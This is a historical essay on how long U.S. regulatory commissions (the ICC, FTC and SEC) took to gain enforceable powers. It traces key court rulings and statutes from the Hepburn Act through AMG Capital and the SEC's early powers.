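The act extended the commission's authority to oil pipelines, express companies and sleeping-car companies. It also defined transportation to include storage, refrigeration and the use of terminals, so a railroad could not avoid a limit on its freight rate by overcharging for ice. Railroads had to give thirty days' notice of any rate change, up from ten days or less. The commission grew from five members to seven.

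### The charge for delivering cattle in Chicago

A dispute over $1 a car shows how the new procedure worked. Railroads that brought cattle to Chicago delivered them to the Union Stockyards over track owned by the stockyards company. Until 1894 the price of the journey included this delivery. That year the company began charging railroads between 80 cents and $1.50 a car to use its track, and the railroads responded by charging shippers a separate $2 a car for delivery, without taking the old delivery cost out of the main rate. The commission concluded that shippers were paying for part of the service twice, and ordered the railroads to reduce the new charge to $1.

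*Stickney v. I.C.C.* (1908), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, recounts what followed. The railroads refused to comply, and the commission sued, won at trial and lost on appeal. It issued a second order and lost in three courts, ending with the Supreme Court in 1902. In February 1903 the Cattle Raisers' Association of Texas and the Chicago Live Stock Exchange asked the commission to reopen the case, and in August 1905 the commission ordered the reduction a third time. Apparently nothing further happened for more than a year.

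In December 1906, a little over three months after the Hepburn Act took effect, the same two associations complained again. A year later the commission issued its fourth order, which set a maximum of $1 from 1 February 1908, later postponed to 15 May. The railroads could no longer ignore the order. On 7 May they filed what later court opinions describe as the first suit to set aside one of the commission's orders.

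The railroads won. Three judges restrained the commission from enforcing the order, and the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed their decision in November 1909. Justice Brewer, who had also written the maximum rate opinion in 1897, wrote for the Court that a railroad did not have to change a charge unless that particular charge had been found unreasonable. The delivery charge was reasonable on its own, because delivering a car of cattle cost the railroads about $2, and some of them more. The commission had accepted in the earlier case that the charge was reasonable if judged only by cost. If shippers were paying too much in total, Brewer wrote, the excess had to be in the main rate, and they should have complained about that rate.

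The commission's argument had already weakened by 1902. The main rate from some places had fallen by $10 to $15 a car, far more than the dollar in dispute, but the commission had refused to consider this because the complaint was only about the delivery charge. The 1906 Act gave the commission much stronger powers and would have let it order a lower main rate if it could show that the rate was too high, but the cattle shippers had brought the same complaint as before.

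The new procedure was at least faster. The railroads' suit went through both courts in less than nineteen months, while the three major cases of the 1890s had each taken three to five years from order to final ruling. The commission later gained authority over the stockyards company whose track charge had started the dispute. In *United States v. Union Stock Yard & Transit Co.* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company had to file its prices and stop unlawful discrimination, as railroads did.

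### The Illinois Central ruling

Six weeks after the cattle decision, the Supreme Court answered the question the Senate had avoided. The case was about coal cars. Soft-coal mines could not practically store their coal, so on days when cars were short, a mine's output depended on how many it received. The Illinois Central Railroad gave each mine a share of the available cars. It did not count the cars it sent to collect coal for its own engines, so a mine that sold fuel to the railroad received those cars in addition to its share.

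If a mine's fair share was ten cars and the railroad sent six more for its own fuel, the mine got sixteen under the railroad's rule. In April 1908 the commission ordered the railroad to count the six toward the ten, which left six more ordinary cars for other mines. It argued that the railroad was using the extra cars to get cheap coal from favored mines, and that this hurt their competitors.

The railroad sued, and the circuit court blocked the part of the order about the railroad's own fuel cars, reasoning that coal a railroad buys for its engines is not commerce once it leaves the mine. On 10 January 1910, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the commission in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Illinois Central Railroad Company*. Justice Edward White wrote that a court reviewing an order should consider whether it violated the Constitution and whether it fell within the authority Congress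 had delegated. A court could also ask whether the commission had used that authority so unreasonably that it had in substance exceeded it, but could not set aside a lawful order because it thought the order unwise.

The government's lawyers had wanted even less review. They compared an order to an act of Congress and argued that courts should not look at the commission's reasoning. White's third question gave judges more discretion than that, and a hostile court could presumably have used it to cancel many orders. But the railroads had lost the broad review that Aldrich wanted for them.

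The Supreme Court had been moving this way since May 1907, when it wrote in *Illinois Central Railroad Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission* that the commission's findings deserved the weight due to a tribunal "informed by experience". The encyclopedia entry *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Illinois Central Railroad* credits the Hepburn Act and a ruling that year with starting the commission's revival.

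The cattle decision fits this approach better than it first appears to. Brewer accepted the commission's view of what delivery cost, and held that the Act did not allow the commission to reduce a charge that its own findings supported.

### The Mann-Elkins Act and the Commerce Court

The commission still could not stop a rate increase before it took effect. A railroad could give thirty days' notice and then collect the higher rate while a complaint was pending. In June 1910 Congress passed the Mann-Elkins Act, formally *An Act To create a commerce court* (U.S. Congress, 1910), which let the commission suspend a new rate for up to 120 days while it held a hearing, and for another six months if the hearing ran over. The railroad had to prove that an increase was reasonable. The act also let the commission open cases and issue orders without a complaint, and extended its authority to telegraph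 and telephone companies.

The power to suspend rates may have been worth more to a shipper than the power to set them. A merchant who expected to pay an extra 10 cents per 100 pounds during the year the commission took to hear a complaint could now keep paying the old rate for about ten of those months.

The same Act restored the commission's control over short-haul pricing, which it had mostly lost in the Alabama Midland case of 1897. A railroad that wanted to charge less for a longer haul than for a shorter one now needed the commission's permission, and the commission could attach conditions. Railroads challenged this power too, and the Commerce Court ruled against the commission, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the power in 1914.

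The Commerce Court, a new court with five judges, took over from the circuit courts all suits about the commission's orders. Suing did not suspend an order. The judges could suspend one for up to sixty days in an emergency, but they had to specify the irreparable damage the railroad would otherwise suffer. Many members of Congress had opposed the court from the start, and it lasted only three years. In 1913 the Senate removed one of its judges, Robert Archbald, from office after an impeachment. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Appeals from Interstate Commerce Commission*, Congress abolished the court that same year and gave its work to the district courts. The commission kept its powers after this change.

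The federal government ran the railroads during the First World War, and the Transportation Act of 1920 returned them to their owners under a much stronger commission. The commission could now set minimum as well as maximum rates, and railroads needed its approval to issue securities or merge. The uniform accounts of 1907 became more useful. *From Rate Regulation to Financial Control*, a paper on the commission's accounting policy, describes how the commission used railroads' rates of return in the 1920s to restrain speculation in their securities and promote regional mergers. That system ended when it could not cope with the Great Depression.

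### Whom the powers served

Some historians and economists, known as revisionists, dispute the assumption that a stronger commission was good for shippers and bad for railroads. In the 1960s Gabriel Kolko and Paul MacAvoy argued that railroads gained from federal regulation, because their private agreements to keep prices up kept collapsing and a government commission could help hold them together. Rothbard's history for the Mises Institute quotes an 1879 report by Joseph Nimmo, the government's railroad statistician, who wrote that managers generally saw a confederation of railroads under government control as the only practical remedy for unfair pricing.

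Economists have tested this with event studies, which use unusual share-price movements around a decision to infer what investors expected from it. The researcher first estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market. If railroad shares usually match the market but fall 2% on a day when it rises 1%, the unusual movement is a loss of 3 percentage points. The researcher then checks whether such movements cluster around the dates when Congress, the courts or the commission acted.

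Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, studied the 1887 Act and the laws and rulings that followed it. The Act raised railroad share prices significantly, and the court decisions that restricted the commission in the 1890s lowered them. If investors were right, the railroads that fought the commission in court were weakening regulation that had benefited their shareholders. Prager takes the results as support for the revisionists.

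*Railroad Revisionists Revisited* (Mullin 2000) studies the period from 1910 to 1917, when railroads' costs were rising and the commission repeatedly refused to let them raise their rates. Several of these decisions caused statistically and economically significant losses for shareholders. When the government took over the railroads in 1917, their shares rose sharply. Mullin concludes that the commission had harmed the railroads in these years, contrary to the revisionist view. The 1917 gains are weaker evidence than the earlier losses, because the government promised to pay the owners for the use of their railroads based on past earnings, and investors may have been responding to that guarantee.

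The two studies can both be right. In 1887 investors may have expected a commission that would help prevent price wars. By 1910 the commission had the power to refuse a price increase, and used it. The revisionists have a reasonable case about why the commission began, but it doesn't apply to what Congress and the courts had made of it by then.

Even Prager's finding about 1887 can be explained without a cartel. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, modeled the short-haul ban mathematically. If a railroad charges 40 cents between two cities and 60 cents to a small town between them, the ban forces it to charge the same for both, perhaps 50 cents. The town's shippers gain. The railroad also has less reason to start a price war over city freight, because it would have to cut the town's price too. If its competitors face the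 same problem, city prices rise, and some railroads may earn higher profits without any agreement among them.

Prices did fall on short hauls and rise on long ones after 1887, though critics of the revisionists attribute the long-haul increase to other causes, such as general market conditions. Gilligan and colleagues found that share prices rose for both railroads and companies that shipped over short distances. The railroads that gained most seem to have had many small-town customers and little interference from state regulators sympathetic to farmers. Companies that shipped between big cities probably lost, which a test that treats all shippers as a single group would not detect.

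Event studies of share prices also miss any effect that investors already expected. Suppose investors see a 90% chance that the commission will refuse a rate increase, and a refusal would reduce a share's value from $100 to $90. The share will already trade at about $91 before the decision, so the refusal lowers it by only about 1%, although its real effect is 10%. *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data* (Binder 1985) examined twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that monthly and daily share prices had surprisingly little ability to detect their effects, largely because investors anticipated the announcements. This makes a finding of no effect hard to interpret, and it suggests that the losses Mullin measured were, if anything, underestimates.

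Shippers do not necessarily benefit when shareholders lose money. If the commission held rates so low that railroads could not afford new cars and track, shippers would later have received worse service.

### When the railroad gap ended

| Date | What changed | Time since founding |
|---|---|---|
| June 1906 | Hepburn Act passed | 19 years 4 months |
| January 1910 | Supreme Court limited review of orders | 22 years 11 months |
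| June 1910 | Commission gained power to suspend new rates | 23 years 4 months |
| June 1914 | Supreme Court upheld the restored short-haul power | 27 years 4 months |
| February 1920 | Congress added minimum rates, securities and mergers | 33 years |

The best single date for when the commission gained effective powers is probably January 1910. Its orders began to bind railroads without a court's help in 1906, which is the argument for the earlier date. But the commission had also looked powerful in 1887, before the courts ruled on its authority, and in 1906 Congress again left the courts to decide whether judges could hear the facts again and replace the commission's opinion with their own. If the justices had allowed this, a railroad could still have sued early, had the order suspended, and obtained a second trial.

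The *Illinois Central* case was about coal cars rather than freight rates, but White stated his test for the commission's orders in general. The share-price losses that Mullin found also suggest that from 1910 investors expected railroads to have to accept the commission's decisions. The later dates in the table matter for particular powers. For example, a merchant in Troy, Alabama, who cared only about short-haul prices could fairly have said that the gap lasted until 1914.

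The wait lasted almost 23 years. After ten years and three months, the Supreme Court settled that the 1887 Act did not let the commission set rates. Congress granted that power nine years and one month later, and the courts then took three and a half years to settle how far they would review the commission's use of it. The coal-car order that settled the question took 21 months to go from the commission to a final ruling, about half of that last period.

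## The Federal Trade Commission's long wait for enforceable orders

In 1914 Congress created its second major commission, the Federal Trade Commission, to police competition in nearly every industry. Congress did not copy the Hepburn Act, which since 1906 had penalized railroads for each day they disobeyed an order. Firms could ignore the new commission's orders without penalty until a court also ordered them to comply. Congress fixed this in 1938 for the commission's main law and in 1959 for the other major law it enforced.

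### What Congress wanted in 1914

The commission came out of a long argument about the trusts, the huge companies that dominated industries such as oil and steel. In the 1912 presidential election, Theodore Roosevelt, running for the new Progressive Party, argued that big firms were efficient and that a federal agency should supervise them and set their prices if necessary. Woodrow Wilson, who won, wanted Congress to write precise prohibitions and send offenders to jail. He expected new firms to beat the trusts once the trusts had to compete fairly, and he distrusted government by a "smug lot of experts". His ally Louis Brandeis thought the largest firms were mostly inefficient. Brandeis wanted a commission that would promote uniform cost accounting, so that small firms understood their own costs, and he wanted those firms to share information through trade associations.

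Wilson resisted giving a commission the power to prosecute until the spring of 1914, when Brandeis and others persuaded him. The Federal Trade Commission Act became law on 26 September. It banned "unfair methods of competition" but didn't define them. The Clayton Act, passed three weeks later, was more specific, restricting certain mergers, exclusive contracts and price differences between customers. Both the commission and the Justice Department could enforce it.

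Winerman and Kovacic (2010), in *Outpost Years for a Start-Up Agency*, argue that the vague wording of the 1914 Act let each faction hope the commission would develop in the direction that faction wanted. The Act had "multiple parents with multiple visions", which the five commissioners had to reconcile. It also left open who would decide what "unfair" meant. The commissioners assumed that they would, at least in the first instance, but the courts disagreed.

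### Three violations before a penalty

The commission could investigate a firm, hold a hearing and issue a cease-and-desist order. If the firm disobeyed, the commission had to ask a court of appeals to enforce the order. The court reviewed the order and, if it approved, issued one of its own. The firm risked punishment for contempt only if it then disobeyed the court.

Lawyers called this giving the violator three bites at the apple. Kauper (1966), in *FTC v. Jantzen*, thought "one bite at each of three separate apples" was more accurate, because the commission had to prove a breach first of the statute, then of its own order, and finally of the court's order. The second step was awkward because courts of appeals don't normally hear witnesses. If a firm denied disobeying the commission's order, the judges usually sent the question back to the commission, which held a hearing for them and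 reported its findings.

Under this law, Hartley Movers, the hypothetical firm that collected $270,000 a year in surprise fees, could have kept charging them after the commission ordered it to stop. The commission would have had to gather new evidence and go to court. If that took two years, Hartley would have collected another $540,000, and the court would then have ordered it to stop without fining it for any of the earlier fees.

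Some firms presumably obeyed the commission's first order to avoid the trouble and bad publicity of a lawsuit. The 1914 Act also improved on the railroad law of 1887 because the commission's findings of fact were supposed to be conclusive if testimony supported them, so a firm could not save its evidence for a second trial. But this helped only if judges accepted the findings and agreed that the conduct was illegal.

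### The courts narrow the commission's powers

The commission's first case to reach the Supreme Court concerned the jute bagging and steel ties used to wrap and fasten cotton bales. The Gratz firm, an agent for a manufacturer, had about 75% of a regional market for the ties and would sell them only to customers who also bought its bagging. The commission ordered Gratz to stop in 1918, but the Supreme Court set the order aside in *FTC v. Gratz* (1920). Justice James McReynolds, who as Attorney General had opposed creating a commission, wrote that the courts would decide what counted as an unfair method of competition. He wrote that the term did not cover practices the law had never before regarded as immoral, deceptive or dangerously likely to create a monopoly.

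This removed much of the reason for a new law. If "unfair" meant what courts had already condemned, the commission could do little about practices courts had not yet considered. The decision also rested on a technicality, because McReynolds judged the case by the commission's formal complaint, which had not mentioned Gratz's market share, and ignored the finding that it was 75%. Brandeis, by then a justice, dissented.

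The Court next weakened the commission's authority over facts. In *Curtis Publishing* (1923), a case about a magazine publisher's exclusive contracts, it examined the evidence itself when it would normally have sent the case back. It had some reason to do so, since the commission had reduced extensive testimony to what the justices called a brief and rather vague report. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, joined by Brandeis, wrote separately to say that Congress had meant the commission to find the facts.

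The commission lost much of its access to company records in 1924. The Senate had asked it to investigate the tobacco trade, and it demanded that two manufacturers, American Tobacco and P. Lorillard, hand over a year's correspondence with their wholesale customers. In *FTC v. American Tobacco*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for a unanimous Court that the 1914 Act gave access only to documents that were evidence. Holmes was reluctant to believe that Congress had authorized "fishing expeditions into private papers", and the commission had to show some reason to think the letters contained evidence.

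The commission's demand raised a serious privacy concern, since it had asked for every letter and telegram without saying what it expected to find. But an investigator often can't say what a firm's letters contain before reading them. The Supreme Court accepted this point much later, in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), when it held that an agency could demand information merely to satisfy itself that a company was obeying the law.

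In *FTC v. Eastman Kodak* (1927), the Court limited what the commission could order. Kodak made nearly all the film stock that American movie studios used. It bought three laboratories that printed films and agreed to leave them idle as long as the independent laboratories bought American film, which in practice meant Kodak's. The commission ordered Kodak to end the arrangement and sell the laboratories. The Court held that the commission could not order the sale, because Congress had given it power to stop unfair methods of competition but not a court's broad remedial powers. Kodak could therefore keep the laboratories that had given it leverage over its customers.

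Justice Harlan Stone, joined by Brandeis, dissented from the Kodak ruling. Winerman and Kovacic (2011), in *The William Humphrey and Abram Myers Years*, call the ruling the most damaging of the commission's defeats and think that without it the commission might have become the country's leading authority on mergers. The Clayton Act let the commission order firms to sell shares they had bought unlawfully, but until 1950 a firm could avoid the act's merger provisions by buying a competitor's factories instead of its shares. The Court moved away from the Kodak ruling in the 1960s.

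The commission had been most successful against deception. In *Winsted Hosiery* (1922), the Court let it stop a manufacturer from labeling underwear as wool when much of it was cotton. The Court reasoned that honest manufacturers were losing sales to the mislabeled goods, so deception was a method of competition. This reasoning limited the commission in *FTC v. Raladam* (1931). Raladam sold Marmola, a weight-loss pill made from animal thyroid, and advertised it as safe, but the commission found that it could be dangerous. The Court was willing to assume that the advertising was unfair and that stopping it would benefit the public, but it set the order aside because the commission had not shown that the advertising hurt any competitor.

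A product could therefore harm its buyers while the commission had no authority to stop the advertising. If every weight-loss pill on the market was equally fraudulent, the advertising might not injure any honest competitor. The commission brought a new case with evidence about competitors and won in 1942, eleven years after it lost the first.

The Court partly reversed course in *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.* (1934). Keppel sold penny candy in assortments where a few wrappers hid a coin, so some children got their candy free. Manufacturers who objected to teaching children to gamble lost sales to competitors who used the scheme. No court had treated the practice as an antitrust violation, and the commission would have lost under a strict reading of *Gratz*. Justice Stone, writing for a unanimous Court, held that Congress had deliberately left the term "unfair methods of competition" open to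 new practices, and that the commission's judgment deserved weight. The courts still made the final decision, and the commission still had to show an effect on competition, so *Keppel* did not close the gap that *Raladam* had opened.

| Power | Ruling that narrowed it | What restored it | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating new practices as unfair | *Gratz*, 1920 | *Keppel*, 1934 (in part) | 14 |
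| Demanding company records | *American Tobacco*, 1924 | *Morton Salt*, 1950 | 26 |
| Ordering a firm to sell a business | *Eastman Kodak*, 1927 | Supreme Court rulings in the 1960s | More than 30 |
| Stopping deception that hurts only customers | *Raladam*, 1931 | Wheeler-Lea Act, 1938 | 7 |

### Why the commission kept losing

Winerman and Kovacic put much of the blame on the commission itself. In 1924 it had a staff of 309, including ninety lawyers, but only thirty-five handled litigation. Between 1921 and 1925 it brought 549 cases, or about four new ones a year for each litigator. That might have been manageable if the cases had been small, but in 1922 seven major cases occupied twenty-one of its twenty-eight trial lawyers, leaving seven for all the others.

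The commissioners caused part of this overload themselves. For a time they believed they had to file a complaint whenever they had reason to think a firm was breaking the law and a case would serve the public interest. They later decided they could choose which cases to bring. They had less control over the investigations the Senate kept requesting, since one house of Congress could order a study but could not provide extra money for it.

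Nobody at the commission had the authority to set priorities for long. After 1916 the chairmanship rotated among the commissioners every year, and the chairman mainly presided over meetings. The commissioners sometimes met for twenty or more hours a week and voted on matters as small as office space and individual employees' pay. All five original members had left within thirty-nine months. The staff then quadrupled during the First World War, mostly to calculate costs for other agencies, and halved afterward.

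The commission's written decisions often gave too little reasoning to persuade a judge. In *Gratz*, it accused the firm of violating both the 1914 Act and the Clayton Act, then dropped the Clayton Act charge without explanation. In 1919 it ruled against Beech-Nut, a food company that refused to supply stores that undercut its suggested prices. The commission cited no earlier cases, although the Supreme Court had decided a closely related one, *Colgate*, only four weeks before. The commission's lawyers argued the Beech-Nut case more fully on appeal and won it in 1922 by five votes to four, but the Court narrowed the order. The commission soon dropped many similar cases.

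The commission's challenge to the oil companies is perhaps the clearest example of its overreach. Refiners supplied gas stations with cheap tanks and pumps on condition that the stations use them only for the supplier's gasoline. The commission filed dozens of complaints and, apparently to avoid writing separate decisions, attached a list of seventeen companies to one decision. In 1923 a unanimous Supreme Court rejected the commission's case, partly because a station could buy its own pump for a fairly small sum.

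Winerman and Kovacic both worked at the commission when they published this account, Kovacic as a commissioner, and their view of it is kinder than that of most earlier studies. Although a 1969 American Bar Association report accused the commission of spending its time on trivial matters, Winerman and Kovacic point out that in the 1920s it took on U.S. Steel, RCA, Kodak and the major oil companies. If they are right, the commission's problem was closer to overambition, since it started more big cases than it could handle well.

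Another explanation is that hostile courts would have ruled against the commission however well it wrote its decisions. The biscuit cases of 1924 support this. National Biscuit, which had about half the national market, let chain stores combine the orders of all their branches to earn a quantity discount, but refused the same discount to independent grocers who bought together. The commission made detailed findings about market shares, delivery costs and lost customers. A court of appeals still reversed it, reasoning that the Clayton Act did not protect competition among a seller's customers. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in a private lawsuit in 1929, too late to save the commission's orders. Winerman and Kovacic themselves suspect that judges resented sharing their authority over competition law with a rival body.

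Other accounts blame presidents' appointees, and most focus on William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman who joined the commission in February 1925 and once called it "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury". He did change its direction for a while, but the Court had decided *Gratz*, *Curtis* and *American Tobacco* before he arrived, and the commission had voted for the Kodak order in April 1924. Winerman and Kovacic also find that Humphrey's early dominance had faded by 1927, when another Republican, Abram Myers, began to win most of the disputes between the two men.

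Weak opinions and unsympathetic judges together explain the record better than either does alone. The statute itself, however, let firms disobey an order without penalty. In 1919, Commissioner Victor Murdock asked Congress for civil penalties and for a separate power over unfair acts that did not involve competition, but Congress did not grant both until 1938.

### The Wheeler-Lea Act of 1938

The Wheeler-Lea Act, which took effect on 21 March 1938, added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to the ban on unfair methods of competition. The commission no longer had to show that a competitor had been injured before it could act against a product such as a fraudulent weight-loss pill.

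The new act also gave a firm sixty days to ask a court of appeals to review an order. The order became final when that time ran out or, if the firm sued and lost, when the review ended. After that, each violation could cost the firm up to $5,000 in a civil suit in a federal district court. Firms already under orders got sixty days from the date of the act to challenge them. The commission no longer had to prove disobedience once before it could ask for a penalty. Like the railroads after 1906, a firm that disliked an order had to go to court itself.

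Almost twenty-three and a half years had passed since the Federal Trade Commission's founding. The railroad commission had waited about as long, but it had spent its first decade acting as though it could set rates, whereas it was clear in 1914 that the trade commission's orders carried no automatic penalty.

The change did not apply to orders under the Clayton Act, which had its own enforcement procedure because the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Federal Reserve Board also enforced parts of it. The Wheeler-Lea Act rewrote only the procedure in the Federal Trade Commission Act. From 1938, orders under that act carried penalties of $5,000 for each violation, but a firm could disobey a Clayton Act order until a court ordered it to comply.

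According to Kauper, the commission repeatedly asked Congress to fix this, including in at least six annual reports between 1946 and 1958. Several bills failed, including one that passed the Senate in 1958 but not the House. The *Ruberoid* case of 1952 had made the problem worse. A court of appeals upheld an order against a roofing manufacturer for charging competing customers different prices, but refused to enforce it. The Supreme Court agreed that the commission first had to show that the company had disobeyed the order. After the ruling, a firm could challenge an order, lose, and still face no penalty for its next violation.

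The case against the Nash-Finch Company shows how long the old procedure could last. The commission accused the company of Clayton Act violations in 1941 and ordered it to stop in 1947. Ten years later, the commission began a hearing on whether the company had obeyed. It abandoned the hearing in 1959 because it thought a new law had made the hearing unnecessary. It lost a lawsuit on that question in 1961 and started again in 1963. The company then sued to determine what kind of hearing the commission was holding, and the matter was still pending in 1966, twenty-five years after the complaint. Kauper blames much of the delay on the commission, which had chosen a far more formal hearing than the law required.

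Congress passed the Finality Act on 23 July 1959, almost forty-five years after the commission's founding. It gave Clayton Act orders the same sixty-day rule and the same $5,000 penalty, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. The case of the publisher Hearst soon showed the difference. The commission filed a complaint against the company in February 1959 and obtained an agreed order in 1960. By 1962 Hearst had to pay $40,000 for violating that order.

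### Four hundred old orders

The Wheeler-Lea Act had brought existing orders under its new procedure, but the Finality Act didn't mention them. One lawyer called this "incredible inadvertence". The commission announced within days that the new penalties applied to every outstanding order anyway, but a court of appeals ruled in 1961 that they did not.

Everyone then seems to have assumed that the old three-step procedure still covered the old orders. Jantzen, a clothing company, challenged that assumption too. In 1958 it had agreed to an order against discriminating among its customers, and the commission issued the order in January 1959, six months before the Finality Act. Jantzen later admitted violating the order, but argued that Congress had abolished the old procedure without making the new one available for old orders. In 1966 a court of appeals agreed, so nobody could enforce the order,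 and the commission had almost 400 others like it.

Kauper, writing that year, found the reasoning hard to fault and doubted that the Supreme Court would reverse it. He also thought the practical damage was smaller than the commission claimed. The commission could bring a new case against any firm still breaking the law and obtain a new order with penalties attached. But he saw a loss in some cases, because orders sometimes prohibited conduct that was legal in itself to prevent a repeat offense. If a firm violated such an order, the commission might have no grounds for a new case.

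The Supreme Court reversed the decision in March 1967. It could not believe that the law's sponsors, who favored strong antitrust enforcement, had meant to release about 400 proven violators. Justice John Marshall Harlan II concurred in the result but admitted that he had great difficulty reaching it from the statute. The commission kept its 400 orders but could enforce them only through the slow procedure it had spent more than a decade trying to replace.

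### Geritol

Even under the 1938 procedure, a determined firm could delay a penalty for years. J. B. Williams advertised Geritol, an iron and vitamin tonic, on television as a remedy for tiredness caused by "iron-poor blood". Most tired people are tired for reasons other than a lack of iron, and Geritol would not help them.

The commission filed its complaint in December 1962, and in September 1965 it ordered J. B. Williams to say in its advertising that most tired people don't have an iron deficiency. The company asked a court of appeals to review the order. An order became final only when the review ended, so the company could keep running its commercials until then without risking a penalty. The court upheld nearly all of the order in August 1967.

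J. B. Williams and its advertising agency then made new commercials. The commission decided that these broke the order too, and in 1969 it began penalty proceedings. It could not file the suit itself, because the Wheeler-Lea Act required it to send the facts to the Attorney General. The Justice Department sued in April 1970, and in January 1973 a district judge ordered the company to pay $456,000 and the agency to pay $356,000.

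The two firms appealed again. In 1974 a court of appeals set the penalties aside, largely because the Constitution entitled the firms to a jury trial on whether the commercials had violated the order. The case seems to have ended in 1976 with a much smaller penalty of around $280,000.

| Stage of the Geritol case | Date | Time since complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | December 1962 | – |
| Commission's order | September 1965 | 2 years 9 months |
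| Order upheld on appeal | August 1967 | 4 years 8 months |
| Penalty suit filed | April 1970 | 7 years 4 months |
| First penalty judgment | January 1973 | 10 years 1 month |
| Penalties set aside | 1974 | More than 11 years |

The commission had full legal authority throughout this period, and the courts upheld its order. The delay came from the many separate decisions needed before Geritol's sellers paid anything, and from the commission's dependence on another department to file the suit. The case also involved a genuine dispute, because the new commercials differed from the old ones and a jury could reasonably be asked whether they gave viewers the required warning.

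### Injunctions, rules and refunds

Congress dealt with some of these delays in 1973, in a law mainly about the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline. The law let the commission ask a district court for an injunction without first holding its own hearing. It also allowed the commission to bring certain suits itself if the Attorney General did not act within ten days, and it doubled the maximum penalty to $10,000 for each violation. Inflation adjustments have since raised that maximum above $50,000.

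In the same year, a court of appeals confirmed that the commission could write binding rules for whole industries. The case concerned a rule requiring gas stations to post octane ratings on their pumps, and the trial judge had held that the commission had no power to issue such rules. The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 wrote this power into law for unfair or deceptive practices, but its hearing requirements made new rules slow to adopt. The commission could now seek penalties the first time a firm knowingly broke one of these rules. The act also let it sue for refunds to customers, but if it started with a cease-and-desist order, it had to wait until the order was final and then prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

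The 1973 injunction power gave the commission a quicker way to obtain refunds. Federal judges who issue injunctions can often order other remedies as well, and from around 1980 courts used that authority to order refunds in the commission's cases. By 2010, when Winerman and Kovacic described the practice, it was an ordinary part of the commission's fraud work.

The Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). A lower court had ordered Scott Tucker, whose companies made payday loans on misleading terms, to pay $1.27 billion. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for a unanimous Court that the 1973 law provided only for injunctions, which stop future conduct, and not for repayment. He added that Congress was unlikely to have attached conditions to refunds in 1975 if the commission could already get them without any. This strong textual argument resembles Justice Brewer's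 reasoning about railroad rates in 1897. In both cases, the Court found that the statute did not grant a power the agency had used for years, about four decades in the trade commission's case.

The commission can still get refunds by the slower route, or under other statutes. In September 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon under a law about online subscriptions. But if no rule or special statute covers a fraud, the commission has to win an order first and then a second case, and the seller may have spent the money by then.

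### The commission of 1935 and the commission now

After President Franklin Roosevelt fired Humphrey, the Supreme Court had to decide in 1935 what kind of body the commission was. The Court described it as an assistant to Congress and the courts that wrote reports when Congress asked and advised judges on remedies in antitrust cases. The Court regarded the commission as acting partly like a legislature and partly like a court even when it brought and decided its own cases against firms.

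*Trump, President of the United States, et al. v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court case, contrasts that description with the commission's present work. The commission now enforces about 80 statutes, writes rules with the force of law, and sues in federal court for penalties and refunds. It can also require a firm to obey its orders before the case reaches a court, with monetary penalties if the firm does not comply. The commission could already bring cases in-house in 1935, but its orders did not carry penalties until 1938.

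Lawyers disagree about how large the change is. *The Original FTC* (Nachmany, 2025) argues that the powers Congress added after 1935 made the commission a different kind of agency. The Supreme Court went further, calling the 1935 description "almost fictional" and concluding that the commission had exercised executive power even then. The commission could have belonged to the executive branch and still been weak. In 1935 it could investigate Raladam, publish its findings and order the company to stop, but Raladam would have owed nothing for disobeying until a court issued its own order.

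## The Securities and Exchange Commission and the late arrival of fines

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, after the crash of 1929, to oversee the sale and trading of shares and bonds. Until 1990 it could not fine an ordinary company for publishing false accounts, or even ask a court to do so in a civil case. Judged by fines alone, the gap lasted 56 years. But the commission could hurt firms in other ways from the start, and as late as 1984 its staff told Congress that it had little need for fines except against insider trading.

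### The powers of 1934

The commission inherited the Securities Act of 1933 from the Federal Trade Commission, which had administered it for the first year. Under that law, a company that wanted to sell new securities by mail or across state lines first had to file a registration statement describing its business and finances, which took effect on the twentieth day after filing. If the commission found a falsehood or an important omission, it could hold a hearing and issue a stop order, which made it illegal to continue selling the securities.

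The U.S. Congress added much wider powers in the Securities Exchange Act, which took effect in stages from 1 July 1934. Examiners could inspect brokers' books at any time. The commission could suspend a broker from an exchange for up to a year or expel him, and it could halt trading in a share for ten days without a hearing. If an exchange refused to change its rules on matters such as trading hours or brokers' commissions, the commission could rewrite those rules. It could also investigate suspected violations, issue subpoenas and ask a district court for an injunction. It still needed a court to make a witness answer, but anyone who ignored a subpoena without good reason risked a year in prison.

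Several provisions spared the SEC problems that had crippled the railroad commission. In 1890, a railroad could ignore an order from that commission and save its evidence for a second trial. A firm could challenge an SEC order in a court of appeals, but the judges had to accept the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them, and any new evidence went to the SEC first. The order also stayed in force during the appeal unless the court suspended it.

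The 1934 Act did not let the commission fine anyone and gave it no general power to issue cease-and-desist orders. A person who willfully broke the law could face a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison, but only if the Attorney General chose to prosecute and won a conviction. The commission could put a dishonest broker out of business, but if a manufacturer published false accounts, it usually had to ask a judge to order the company not to do it again. It could also stop the company's shares from trading on an exchange, but that would have hurt the shareholders it was supposed to protect.

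### The stock exchange and the utilities

James Landis, the commission's second chairman, had helped to write the 1933 law, and Henriques (2023), in *Taming the Street*, calls him important to the survival of the 1934 bill. The registration system gave the commission leverage over companies that needed to raise money. A company about to sell shares could not easily wait months to find out whether the sale was legal, so delay usually hurt the company more than it hurt the commission.

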